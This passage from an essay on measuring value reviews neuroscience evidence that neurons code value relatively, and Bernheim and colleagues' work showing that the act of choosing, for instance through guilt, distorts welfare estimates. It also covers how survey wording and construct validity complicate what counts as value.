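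Some human behaviour fits this account. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to take the latter, which had a clearly lower value but had been the right choice in its original pair.

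Recordings from monkeys are also hard to reconcile with a fixed scale of value. In an early study, neurons responded strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse, but weakly to the same reward when the alternative was better. Hayden and Niv interpret this as relative preference. They acknowledge that the neurons may instead adjust their limited range of responses to the values on offer, and that other studies have found more stable responses.

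Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. An experimenter would show an animal two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, in a combination it has never seen, and compare its neurons' response with their response to one picture promising 0.2 millilitres. Matching responses would suggest that the neurons track the total amount of juice rather than the identity of a familiar picture. The response should also stay the same when mere exposure changes the animal's preference. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tested whether the responses add up in this way.

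Even a positive result would not show how far apart different values are. Both offers contain the same amount of juice, so the responses to them should match each other whether value is proportional to the amount or to its square root.

The signal's meaning also varies between experiments. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) found that its relationship to value in macaques was the reverse of the usual one in humans. *Neural activity in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflecting the intention to save* reports a negative relationship at the moment of choice, in a task where people chose whether to save or spend a reward. *Appearance Matters*, a study of food packaging, found no significant link between activity in this region and either attractiveness or choice, possibly because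 the scanner picked up little signal from it. A researcher therefore has to establish what the signal means in each new task, which requires some other measure of value.

### Are people better off with what the estimate ranks higher?

If a student values chocolate more than raisins, she should be more satisfied after receiving chocolate, or at least keep it when offered raisins instead. These tests come closer to measuring what a policymaker wants to know, but they also have problems.

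Keeping a snack is weak evidence of preferring it because people can be reluctant to part with what they own, as the chocolate owners in the Zurich experiment seemed to be. An experimenter can partly correct for this by giving snacks out at random. Suppose 100 people receive chocolate and 100 receive raisins, and 10 chocolate owners and 30 raisin owners accept a swap. Reluctance to trade affects both groups, so the difference suggests that chocolate is more popular. But a swap is also a choice, and an attractive wrapper could influence it as much as any other choice.

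In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) explain why choices may be misleading even when people make no mistakes. They adapt an example in which Norma divides money between herself and a friend. Suppose keeping everything is worth 8 to her and an equal split is worth 5, but choosing to keep everything would make her feel guilt that subtracts 4. That choice would then be worth only 4 to her, so she splits the money. If someone else gave her all of it, she would feel no guilt, and the outcome would be worth the full 8.

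Asking Norma whether she would like someone else to decide doesn't help. If she knows that this person will give her everything, she will feel responsible for that choice too. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding more such stages never solves the problem unless the researcher assumes that choices at some stage carry no feelings of their own, an assumption that no choice can test. A student on a diet may be in Norma's position, enjoying chocolate when a friend hands it to her but feeling guilty when she picks it herself. An estimator would then measure what choosing chocolate is worth to her, which is less than what eating it is worth.

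Asking people how satisfied they are avoids this problem, but their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Bernheim and colleagues imagine Norman, who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness on scales where higher is better. His overall well-being is 4.5 if both count equally, 4 if hunger counts twice as much, and 5 if tiredness does. If the word "happiness" makes him think mainly of food and "satisfaction" mainly of energy, he may honestly answer 4 when asked about his happiness and 5 when asked about his satisfaction.

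The researchers combine the two kinds of evidence. People report several separate feelings about each outcome, and their choices let the researchers estimate how much weight they give each feeling. The researchers can then apply those weights to outcomes that people did not choose.

In an online study, 2,740 participants chose between two ways to divide money with a partner in some tasks, while a computer set the division in others. After each decision, participants reported their guilt, pride, happiness, financial satisfaction, overall satisfaction, and sense of fairness and unfairness. Other feelings helped predict the choices in addition to happiness and satisfaction.

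According to the estimated weights, people were better off with a given division when the computer assigned it than when they chose it, and the gap was larger for less equal divisions. Choices therefore exaggerated how much people gained from equality, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two divisions. An estimator could have predicted those choices perfectly and still ranked the two outcomes wrongly for someone who received one without choosing.

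Guilt may not be the whole explanation. In another version, participants learned that the computer had picked at random from the same two divisions. They were then equally well off with the less equal division whether they or the computer had chosen it. If responsibility for the outcome caused the loss, they should have been better off when the computer chose. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that merely knowing about a more profitable alternative makes people feel worse.

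The method can also inherit biases from people's choices, because its weights come from them. If people habitually act as though pride matters more than it does, the measure of welfare would be distorted too. Participants also reported their feelings straight after each decision, and those feelings may not match how satisfied they would be a week later.

The meaning of a mismatch with later satisfaction also depends on how the researcher defines value. Cronbach and Meehl warn that people cannot agree on whether a measure is valid unless they roughly agree on a theory of the attribute. Someone who defines aggressiveness as open attacks and someone who includes hidden hostility may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Similarly, if a student keeps choosing chocolate but enjoys raisins more, an estimator that ranks chocolate higher is right about what guides her choices, though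 not about what satisfies her.
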